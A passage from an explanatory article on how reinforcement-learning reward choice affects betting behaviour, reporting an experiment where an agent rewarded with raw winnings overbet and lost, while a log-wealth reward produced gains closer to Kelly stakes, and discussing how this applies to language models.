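which peaks at F = 0.25, the Kelly answer for this game, and turns negative once F passes 0.5.

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), Baumann, Noorani and colleagues trained an agent with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, using the money won or lost on each toss as the reward. After 100,000 practice games, they ran the trained agent 100 times for 1,000 tosses each. The median run ended with 0.00025 units, a loss of about 1.3% per toss.

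The agent didn't learn to invest everything, because it had to estimate the expected value from its practice games rather than calculate it. A few of those games included long winning streaks and enormous payoffs, which made large investments look good. Such streaks were mostly absent from the 100 test runs, and the average final sum was only 115. Over a million runs, the average rose to about 48,000.

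They then trained the agent again with the change in log-wealth as the reward. The median run now ended with 5,645 units and the average with 15,883. Constantly investing 10% would produce about the same figures, so the second agent probably invested too little. At the Kelly share of 25%, the median would have been close to 50,000. Even so, changing only the reward turned the typical result from a loss into a gain.

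Language models also go through reinforcement learning, but they won't necessarily learn to overbet. The agent in the experiment knew only what money it had won and lost, whereas a language model has already learned from a great deal of text, including explanations of why betting everything leads to ruin.

The rewards also differ. A language model in training typically earns a reward for a correct answer or for one that a rater likes. Suppose a correct answer to a mathematics problem earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The model then maximises its expected reward by being right as often as possible. If the problem asks for the stake that maximises long-run growth on a 60% coin, the model earns its reward by answering 20%, so training can maximise expected reward without teaching the model to maximise expected money. The rewards also don't compound from one problem to the next.

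The example would apply more directly if a developer trained a language model to bet, using its winnings as the reward. Training on KellyBench's log-wealth reward would instead push the model towards Kelly stakes.
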